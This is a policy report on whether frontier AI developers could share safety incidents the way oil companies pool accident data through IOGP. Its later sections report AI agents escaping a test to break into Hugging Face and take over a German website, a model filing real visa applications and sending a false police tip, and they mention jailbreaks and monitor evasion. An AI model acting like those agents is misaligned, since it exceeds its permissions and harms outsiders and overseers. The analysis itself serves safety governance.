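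Responsible Care may have affected accidents differently from pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care cut members' accidents by 69.3%, or 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. They counted an accident if it killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

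In the raw figures, however, members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. The researchers argued that companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join. To correct for this, they used the share of a company's toxic emissions that the law already required it to cut. Joining required little extra of a company with a high share, because it had to reduce those emissions anyway. The researchers assumed that the share had no direct effect on accidents.

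The main result depends heavily on that correction, which implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The result was also significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A modest benefit is therefore more believable than a cut of two-thirds.

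Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents.

Even the favourable result would not easily apply to IOGP. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran thought Responsible Care worked by getting senior managers to pay attention. Chief executives had to sign annual safety reports, and those from leading companies put pressure on the others at regional meetings. IOGP identifies companies by code, so a chief executive with a bad record has less to fear from peers at other companies.

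Airlines are a closer parallel, since their employees send in reports of hazards and mistakes. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says in *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) that voluntary reporting programmes have "significantly contributed" to the country's safety record, including through better training and maintenance procedures. The FAA is well placed to know what changed after a report, but it also runs the system it is praising. Its statement does not compare airlines with and without such programmes.

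### How little one company's injury rate reveals

Any comparison also needs a measure that reflects how dangerous the work is. Many companies use the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), partly because injuries are much more common than deaths. But *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found that recordable injuries are still too rare to show much about how safe most companies are.

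The researchers used 15 years of monthly records from ten companies that build infrastructure such as power lines and oil and gas facilities. They fitted a model to each company's past injury rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. Between 96% and 98% of the variation in the rates was random. A company's past rate was a reasonable guide to its future rate only when it covered at least 100 months, so a client who chooses a contractor by last year's TRIR is relying mostly on chance differences.

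The same method gives wide intervals for individual IOGP contributors. A company in the middle of the list, with 16 million hours and the average TRIR of 0.75, would have 12 recordable injuries in a year and a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 1.31. Its underlying rate could therefore be almost as low as that of the best quarter of contributors, or 75% above average. For Kosmos Energy, which had two recordable injuries in 2023, the interval is about 0.6 to 7.7.

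This criticism applies much less to the pooled figures. The 2,783 recordable injuries for 2025 would give the worldwide TRIR to within about 4% if the injuries were independent. The finding that TRIR is 96% to 98% random also comes from monthly counts at construction companies, where a single injury can change the rate greatly. IOGP's average is sound enough, but most companies cannot tell from one year's injuries whether they are better or worse than average.

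### Injuries that nobody records

A larger sample does not help if companies leave injuries out. Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, lists under-reporting and "case management" among the problems with TRIR. Case management can mean caring properly for an injured worker, but a company can also use it to keep an injury out of the statistics, for example by steering the worker towards treatment that counts as first aid.

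IOGP's own figures give some reason to suspect that injuries are undercounted. The TRIR of 0.06 for China in 2025 equals one recordable injury a year among more than 8,000 full-time workers. It is hard to believe that so few people doing industrial work needed more than first aid. The figures cannot show whether workers kept quiet about injuries, supervisors discouraged reporting, or companies understood the definitions differently.

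Fear of reprisals may keep some workers from reporting injuries. In a survey of crew at Transocean, the drilling contractor that owned the Deepwater Horizon, 46% felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey took place weeks before the blowout, according to the slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. It asked about unsafe situations rather than injuries, but workers who are afraid to report one may also hesitate to report the other.

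Under-reporting is a weaker explanation for the fall in FAR, since a company can hardly pass off a death as first aid.

### When injuries fall and deaths rise

Many safety managers have assumed that serious and minor accidents have the same causes and occur in fixed proportions, and therefore that preventing cuts and sprains also prevents deaths. The idea comes from a pyramid that Herbert Heinrich drew, with many minor injuries at the bottom and a few deaths at the top.

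In IOGP's figures, the fatal accident rate (FAR) and the total recordable injury rate (TRIR) often don't move together as the safety pyramid predicts. JPT reported that they diverged from 2014 to 2016, with FAR ending at about 1.7 even as injury rates fell. In 2018 FAR fell by 8% while TRIR rose by 3%, according to SPE's *IOGP Safety Report Shows Reduction in Fatal Accidents*. In 2025 FAR rose and TRIR fell again.

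Some of this is noise, such as the fall in FAR in 2018, which came from two fewer deaths. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths, but the ten companies they studied had so few deaths that a real link would be easy to miss. The longer trend in construction is better evidence. Recordable injury rates there had declined for a decade without a corresponding fall in the death rate, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. Better gloves and tidier walkways can reduce minor injuries, but they don't protect a worker from a falling load.

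### The Deepwater Horizon's seven good years

When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, BP and Transocean executives were on board to celebrate seven years without a lost-time incident. The Chemical Safety Board's *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators* (2012) uses the visit to show how the two companies had concentrated on personal safety (slips, falls and dropped objects) and given too little attention to major hazards.

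Seven years without a lost time injury may be partly luck. If 125 people work 12 hours a day on a rig, they accumulate a little under 4 million hours in seven years. At IOGP's 2025 rate of 0.25 lost time injuries per million hours, we would expect about one in that time, and more than a third of equally safe rigs would have none. If the true rate were twice as high, about one rig in seven would still have none.

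Even if the crew was unusually good at avoiding injuries, that had little to do with keeping the well under control. The Board found that BP and Transocean had a joint document to reconcile their safety systems, but it covered just six personal safety issues and no major hazards. Transocean's 2004 assessment of major hazards produced 27 recommendations, 23 of them about things like warning signs, protective equipment and storage lockers. It rated a blowout as severe but unlikely. The crew had no written procedure for the pressure test that should have shown whether the cement was holding back the oil and gas, and wrongly concluded that the well had passed.

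Good safety numbers also earned companies awards and executives bonuses. The US offshore regulator had given BP nine safety awards since 1989, and BP was a finalist for another when the well blew out. Transocean based executives' safety bonuses on TRIR and a measure of how severe incidents could have been. After the 11 deaths, it set the TRIR part of the score to zero, but the other part was high enough that senior executives still received bonuses for 2010.

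BP also did well on more technical checks. *US Offshore Program* (2022), a post on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, reports that inspectors found no violations on BP's Gulf production platforms in 2008. Those platforms were a different operation from the drilling rig, so the result did not show that the well was safe.

There had been better warnings. A few months earlier, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, was slow to notice that the well was flowing, and oil and gas reached the rig floor. The blowout preventer worked and nobody died. Transocean wrote an advisory about the incident but did not send it to the Deepwater Horizon. On 8 March 2010, oil and gas flowed up the Macondo well for 33 minutes before anyone realised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). BP investigated the geology to lose less drilling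 time.

The North Sea incident is probably the best argument for sharing in the record, because it was so similar and came in time to help. It also shows that a database is not enough, since Transocean already had the lesson and did not pass it on to its own crew.

### Counting leaks instead of injuries

IOGP answers this criticism with its separate data on process safety events. Since 2014, a group of engineers and data specialists has checked the submissions every year. *Analysis of Process Safety Data Aims To Keep People Alive*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, reports that in the first five years of data, leaks that killed people had different causes from leaks that damaged the environment. A company that concentrated on preventing spills could therefore miss the leaks most likely to kill its workers.

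Counts of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events improve on injury rates and cover a large part of the danger, since explosions, fires and burns caused 13 of the 32 deaths in 2024. But they include only leaks that have already happened. If a crew takes 33 minutes to notice that a well is flowing and then controls it without a release, the incident does not count. IOGP's well control reports can cover such cases, but they do not produce a rate.

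The Chemical Safety Board recommended measuring how well safeguards work before they fail, for example how quickly crews respond when a well starts to flow or how often safety equipment is out of service. Such measures matter because disasters are too rare for their number to show how safe a company is. Danenberger put the number of major oil blowouts in US federal waters at two in about 60,000 wells. At that rate, a company that drilled 100 wells a year would expect one every 300 years, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that its next well was safe.

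The pilot planned at the 2016 summit of regulators and oil companies was meant to collect this kind of information. Nine companies sent data to the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, under a law that protects the original reports from subpoenas and freedom of information requests. The pilot showed that companies will share more than injury figures when the law protects their reports. It could not show that sharing prevents blowouts, because the nine companies would probably have had none during the pilot anyway.

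## What frontier AI developers share about safety today

Frontier AI developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit. The exchange deals mainly with how people could attack or misuse AI models. It is much less clear whether companies tell each other what their own models have done wrong, which would be the closest equivalent of an oil company's accident report.

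### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has had a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information since its launch in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The FMF had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers.

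The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that make a model unsafe or insecure. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and data poisoning, which means tampering with the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
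- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Suppose one company finds a way of phrasing questions that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The same phrasing may well work on other companies' models, so the company sends the prompts to the other five, which can test them and strengthen their own safeguards. This is more like an IOGP safety alert than a set of accident statistics. The FMF tried something similar before the agreement, when it notified researchers at other companies about jailbreaks Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

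Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test models or improve safeguards. AI developers need such a rule more than oil companies do, because a description of what a rival's unreleased model can do could be commercially valuable in a way that a rival's injury rate is not.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the exchange had helped the FMF write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The FMF also planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership.

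The update omits the number of items exchanged, their senders and any example of a flaw that a company fixed as a result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already noted that how companies implement and use the agreement was unclear. Some secrecy is justified, since a published jailbreak may help attackers until every company has blocked it, but publishing the number of items exchanged would not help them. IOGP disclosed how many well control alerts it had issued even when most of them went only to members. Outsiders must rely on the FMF's own claim that its exchange has made models safer, and the companies in the exchange fund the FMF.

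The agreement might cover an incident in which a company loses control of its own model, because the FMF lists "model autonomy" among the capabilities of concern. But a company could comply by warning others about what models can do, without describing its own mistakes.

Competition law also limits how far rivals may coordinate. The FMF says its legal arrangements deal with this. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no exemption to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have still proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

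Companies have a commercial reason to share information about attempts to extract their data, since a competitor could use the data to copy their products. They are also the victims in these cases. Their willingness to warn each other about theft is therefore weak evidence that they would share accounts of their own failures.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them:

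- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of knowledge, usually voluntary, in which participants both give and receive.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body after a specific event, usually because a law requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

In the oil industry, a British company that tells the authorities about a serious injury is reporting, and a crew that closes in a flowing well is responding. IOGP's incident narratives don't fit neatly into reporting, responding or information sharing. A company writes one after a specific accident, as it would a report, but the readers are other companies and the public. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) defines information sharing broadly enough to include "lessons learned", but its three categories of information cover hazards rather than accidents.

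The FMF warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. It also wants governments to set precise thresholds for reporting, because vague ones could bring in so many trivial reports that serious incidents are hard to spot. It considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses and other early warnings.

The oil industry's experience partly supports this, because fear of lawsuits made companies reluctant to describe near misses. But it also suggests that companies may not share many near misses voluntarily. The FMF's members have an interest in keeping any duty to report narrow, since they would have to comply with it.

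### Legal duties in California and the EU

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says these are a limited set of incidents that occur outside evaluations, such as dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, physical injury or death. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

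Developers must also send the office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. From 2027, SB 53 requires the office to publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. This report could become AI's closest equivalent to IOGP's annual statistics, although the state would compile it from compulsory reports.

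California's AI safety law sets a high threshold for reporting. Lawmakers weakened a provision on hacking so that companies must report it only if it causes physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. New York's bill at the time would have required a report even if serious harm was only possible. The old American rule on reporting gas leaks was narrow in a similar way to California's law.

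The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

### Who was told about the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident was an early test of both laws.

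California's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Either limit in the law could explain this, because the agents had escaped from an internal test and no physical injuries were reported. The office added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

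OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. But the EU does not require an independent investigation of such incidents, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. So neither law required OpenAI to explain to its competitors how to avoid a similar breach.

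The public learned the details from OpenAI and from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI allowed to investigate. Their access covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report was still far more detailed than a typical IOGP narrative. Readers could learn from it what the agents did, but not whether managers should have acted sooner.

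Voluntary disclosure also missed at least one incident. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents took over a German website. California's law did not cover it either.

If most incidents fall below California's threshold, the state's first annual report may contain very few, and the low number would reflect the threshold more than the safety of the models.

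### What GovAI recommends

GovAI concluded that existing rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them or that the industry learns from them. It pointed out that the public had heard about recent cases only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into and the developers' own announcements. It made seven recommendations to policymakers:

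- Require companies to report near misses.
- Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Require more reliable ways to identify whose AI agent did something.
- Specify which data developers have to preserve.
- Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
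- Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so and ensure that the whole industry receives the lessons.

The second recommendation would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. The fourth would help in cases like the German website, where the victim may not know which company to contact.

GovAI and the FMF disagree most clearly about near misses, which GovAI wants the law to make companies report and the FMF would mostly leave to voluntary sharing. They agree that companies need some protection to be candid. A candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, and fear of this also held back oil companies.

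### The White House accord and federal guidance

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the FMF but did not sign.

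The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed has four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the others. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

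Most of this sends information to a company's own board, not to other companies. The companies could use the regular meetings to discuss incidents, but the accord's published commitments do not require that. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five tasks for which the companies agreed on dates in December. None of them involves sharing incidents. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

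Separately, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this, according to Hoefer. The task force began a 120-day programme on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so it should finish around mid-February 2027.

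At about the same time, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies define near misses separately and offer companies channels for reporting both to the government.

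The Hugging Face breach would probably meet this definition, although it fell below California's threshold. The federal definition is also broader than the oil industry's equivalent. IOGP would treat a dropped load that hits nobody as a near miss, while an AI agent that escapes from a test can be a full control incident even if it does no damage.

Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October show what such reporting might involve. In the first, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In the second, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Police criticised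 the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic had noticed the tip, so a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have made little difference.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning their own standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He wanted an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

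Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an AI safety standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

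Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The reports did not specify what powers the body would have to enforce its standards.

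The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it seems, because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A body with no legal powers and no government supervision would be closer to IOGP.

Some companies oppose or distrust the plan for an industry standards body. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. IOGP has less of this problem because its members include large and small companies from many countries, and anyone can read its data.

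### Which parts of IOGP's arrangement exist in AI

Frontier AI developers have a confidential exchange and publish some detailed accounts of incidents under their own names, whereas IOGP publishes many short accounts without names. The table compares the main parts of IOGP's arrangement with what existed in AI in early December 2026.

| Part of IOGP's arrangement | Nearest equivalent in frontier AI |
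|---|---|
| Permanent staff who handle companies' confidential data | Yes, the FMF runs an exchange for its six members |
| Quick warnings about a hazard | Yes, but only between FMF members |
| Public list of contributors and what each supplied | In part: the FMF names its members, but not what each has shared |
| Common definitions | In part: voluntary federal definitions of control incidents and near misses |
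| A common form for reporting to the industry | No, though the planned standards body may create one |
| Published incident narratives without company names | No, only accounts that companies or investigators publish under the company's name |
| Pooled public statistics | No, though California's annual report on incidents is due from 2027 |
| A measure of activity for calculating rates, such as hours worked | No |

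Without a common form, nobody can reliably add up the incidents that companies disclose. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could count as 20 incidents, as two because they happened in two months, or as one because they had the same cause. IOGP avoids this problem for fatal accidents by defining incidents and deaths separately.

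## The argument for a similar scheme in AI, premise by premise

An industry-run scheme like IOGP's could work for frontier AI developers if six premises hold:

1. Developers meet the same kinds of failure, so one company's experience is useful to another.
2. They can define failures and count them against a measure of how much people use AI.
3. An account of a failure can leave out the company's name and still teach something.
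4. Sharing these accounts gives away neither commercial secrets nor dangerous knowledge.
5. Contributors gain more than they risk from courts, regulators and competition law.
6. Enough developers join, including those with weaker safety practices.

A complete copy of IOGP's scheme needs all six premises to hold, but if one fails, developers could still copy the parts that don't depend on it. For example, a company can warn others about a hazard without any measure of use, and it can contribute to pooled totals without writing an account of each incident.

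### Whether developers meet the same failures

The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed are similar in that each company had set its AI an artificial task and the AI did something real. An engineer at either company could use the other's account, for example by checking what a model does when part of a test breaks.

Developers also think their safety tests are worth running on each other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on American competition law, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025. Doing so would make little sense if the two companies' models failed in entirely different ways. However, the exercise covered only models that were already public.

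The speed of change in AI is a more serious difficulty. Falling loads kill people in the same way now as in 1991, so an oil company can learn from an old accident narrative. A weakness in an AI model may disappear when the developer replaces the model a few months later. Narratives published on IOGP's timetable, up to 17 months after an accident, could describe models that hardly anyone still uses. But many lessons, such as how testers cut off internet access or who responds to an alarm at night, concern the company more than the model and should last longer.

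Some AI failures may have no smaller version to learn from. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents. Learning this way may be impossible if an AI system escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. Developers could learn partly from near misses, like the one on another Transocean rig before the Macondo blowout. But near misses help only if a disaster gives some warning, so developers would still have to test for dangers that no company has experienced.

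### Counting failures and measuring use

Developers can already start from the definition of control incidents in the 2026 federal guidance. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from press reports, uses looser wording. Its editors do not define harm strictly and ask only for a "plausible argument" that harm occurred (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). With wording that loose, two careful people could count the same year's incidents quite differently.

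Measuring use is harder. For self-driving cars, the obvious unit is the mile. According to *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the crash reports that companies must file in the United States give figures such as crashes per mile. For general-purpose AI, the closest match to IOGP's hours worked would be the hours that AI agents spend on tasks.

Here is an invented example. Company A's agents take an hour over a typical task and Company B's take 15 minutes.

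| Invented figures for one year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 80 |
| Agent hours (millions) | 400 | 100 |
| Tasks (millions) | 400 | 400 |
| Incidents per million agent hours | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Company A looks safer per hour, but Company B looks safer per task. The counts are large enough that chance would not easily explain either difference. The rate per task is the better measure if agents mostly go wrong when they start a job and receive new permissions, and the rate per hour is better if they mostly go wrong after working unsupervised for a long time.

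Hours also depend on how fast an agent's chips run, which makes them a much less stable unit for agents than for oil workers. If Company A moves its agents to faster chips and each task takes half as long, its agents do the same work and cause the same 200 incidents, but in 200 million hours instead of 400 million. Its rate doubles to 1.00, and it now looks worse than Company B on both measures.

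Better monitoring would also make a company look worse. Anthropic took about two months to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the police, and a company that never checked would have had nothing to report. Oil companies that record minor injuries thoroughly have the same disadvantage.

Agent hours could be a commercial secret too, because they would show rivals how fast a company's business was growing. IOGP publishes each contributor's hours, but an AI scheme would probably have to let only its secretariat see them.

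These problems prevent a scheme from ranking companies, but it could still publish combined totals for each type of incident. Each company could also compare its own rate with the previous year's, as long as it allowed for changes in speed. IOGP started with statistics and added narratives six years later. AI developers could start with narratives and add statistics later, since an account of one incident is useful without a rate.

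### Accounts without names

Press reports are a poor substitute for a company's own account. In March 2025 the AI Incident Database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Its founders wanted developers to learn from failures as airlines do, but Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that press reports usually lack the technical detail needed for that. Since 2023 the editors have recorded official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one.

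A fuller account can teach a great deal. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, official investigators published details of how the system and the company had worked. A researcher used these details and other reporting to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. The public knew the company's name, but most of the lessons would have been the same without it.

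The details that make an account useful can also identify the company. A reader who knows which products each developer sells, and which incidents have been in the news, could often match an account to one of six companies. IOGP has more than 50 contributors, and readers can still recognize an accident as public as the drone strike at Khor Mor.

Totals can also reveal information about individual companies. In another invented example, six developers report how often an agent escaped a test environment. The scheme publishes a total of seven incidents from two companies. Company C had five and Company D had two, and each has publicly admitted to one.

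- Company C subtracts its own five from the total. It learns that Company D had two, one of which D has not disclosed.
- Company D subtracts its own two and learns that Company C had five, four of them undisclosed.
- The other four companies, and the public, can work out that C and D had seven between them and have kept five quiet, but not how many belong to each.

IOGP's minimum of two reporting companies would not prevent this, since all six reported. A stricter rule could allow a total to be published only if at least three companies had an incident of that kind. Each would then learn only the others' combined total, although a company with one incident could still guess that a much larger remainder came mostly from one rival. The rule would also hide the rarest incidents, which may be the most serious. Combining several years or types of incident would partly avoid these problems, but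 the totals would be less informative.

Developers may not need as much anonymity as oil companies, because they already publish some accounts of incidents under their own names. They could name the company in accounts of serious incidents, which outsiders would probably identify anyway, and leave the name out for near misses, which are harder to recognise. A company willing to be named still has to worry about how others could use the account against it.

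### Commercial secrets and dangerous knowledge

A barrel of oil sells for the same price whether or not the company that produced it knows how to stop loads falling on its workers, but safety is a large part of what self-driving car companies are trying to sell.

Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations in 2023 about records of crashes and near-crashes. All saw benefits in sharing. One complained that test cars all over the San Francisco Bay Area were collecting "the same data over and over". But companies seldom share more than the law requires, and most interviewees did not want their own data to become public.

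The interviewees worried more about what a rival could infer from the recordings than about privacy or technical problems. A rival could infer how the company defines a dangerous situation, how it builds its machine learning systems, where its cars still fail and who might be liable. Some recordings came from prototypes that the company had never released. Companies already blur the faces of people in the street, and the interviewees thought existing tools could handle the volume of data.

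The records are also expensive to produce, because someone has to find the few dangerous moments in a huge amount of ordinary driving. One interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people labelling data. Another interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. Most participants were engineers or researchers, not the lawyers and executives who would decide whether to share, which may be why competition came up more than lawsuits. The study shows how people close to the data think, but not how common each view is.

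Safety lessons are probably worth more commercially in frontier AI than in oil, but less than in self-driving cars. Customers will pay more for an agent that does not delete the wrong files, so a developer that learns how to prevent this gains a selling point. It would be less willing to share that lesson than an oil company would be to describe a crane accident.

The comparison is weaker for short accounts. Self-driving companies were protecting detailed recordings, while an IOGP narrative is a few paragraphs long. A developer could report that an agent had used a forgotten password to leave a test without revealing how it trained the model. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a shared simulation of dangerous road situations, which each car company could use without showing others its software for handling them. AI developers could similarly exchange a test that reproduces a failure and keep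 the model's records private.

Detailed incident reports could also spread dangerous knowledge, a problem that IOGP hardly has. Few people want to cause a blowout, but many want to get past an AI model's safeguards, so an account of exactly how a user got instructions for making a toxin could help others get them. Developers also train models on public text, so a detailed description of how an agent avoided monitoring could end up in a later model's training data.

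A scheme could deal with much of this by sending full details to members first and publishing a shorter version once they have fixed the flaw. IOGP treats its well control reports in a similar way, though for different reasons. But outsiders would learn less and would have to trust the members about what they left out. Accounts of a company's own mistakes, such as an alarm that nobody answered, would usually need fewer cuts than accounts of a successful attack.

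### Courts, regulators and competition law

Oil companies hesitated to share near misses because a candid report could become evidence in a lawsuit. AI developers have the same worry, and an honest account of an incident might also show that they had not followed their own safety frameworks. California can fine a company for violating its published framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

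Competition law is a further obstacle, although the legal risk of this kind of sharing is probably smaller than feared. American law prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead concludes that exchanging incident reports is unlikely to raise serious concerns and that courts would probably allow most safety collaboration under the rule of reason. Companies would have to leave out commercially sensitive details such as prices and planned release dates.

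Companies may still hold back because they cannot be sure that sharing is legal. In December 2024 the US competition authorities withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. New guidelines would help but would not bind private parties, who bring most competition lawsuits and can win three times their losses. A company can ask the authorities for advice on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, according to the online journal Just Security. According to an article in Lawfare, the mere perception of a risk can be enough to deter cautious companies.

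Others, including OpenAI's policy chief, see antitrust law as less of an obstacle. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The FMF's members have been exchanging information since 2025, so the law has not entirely prevented them from doing so.

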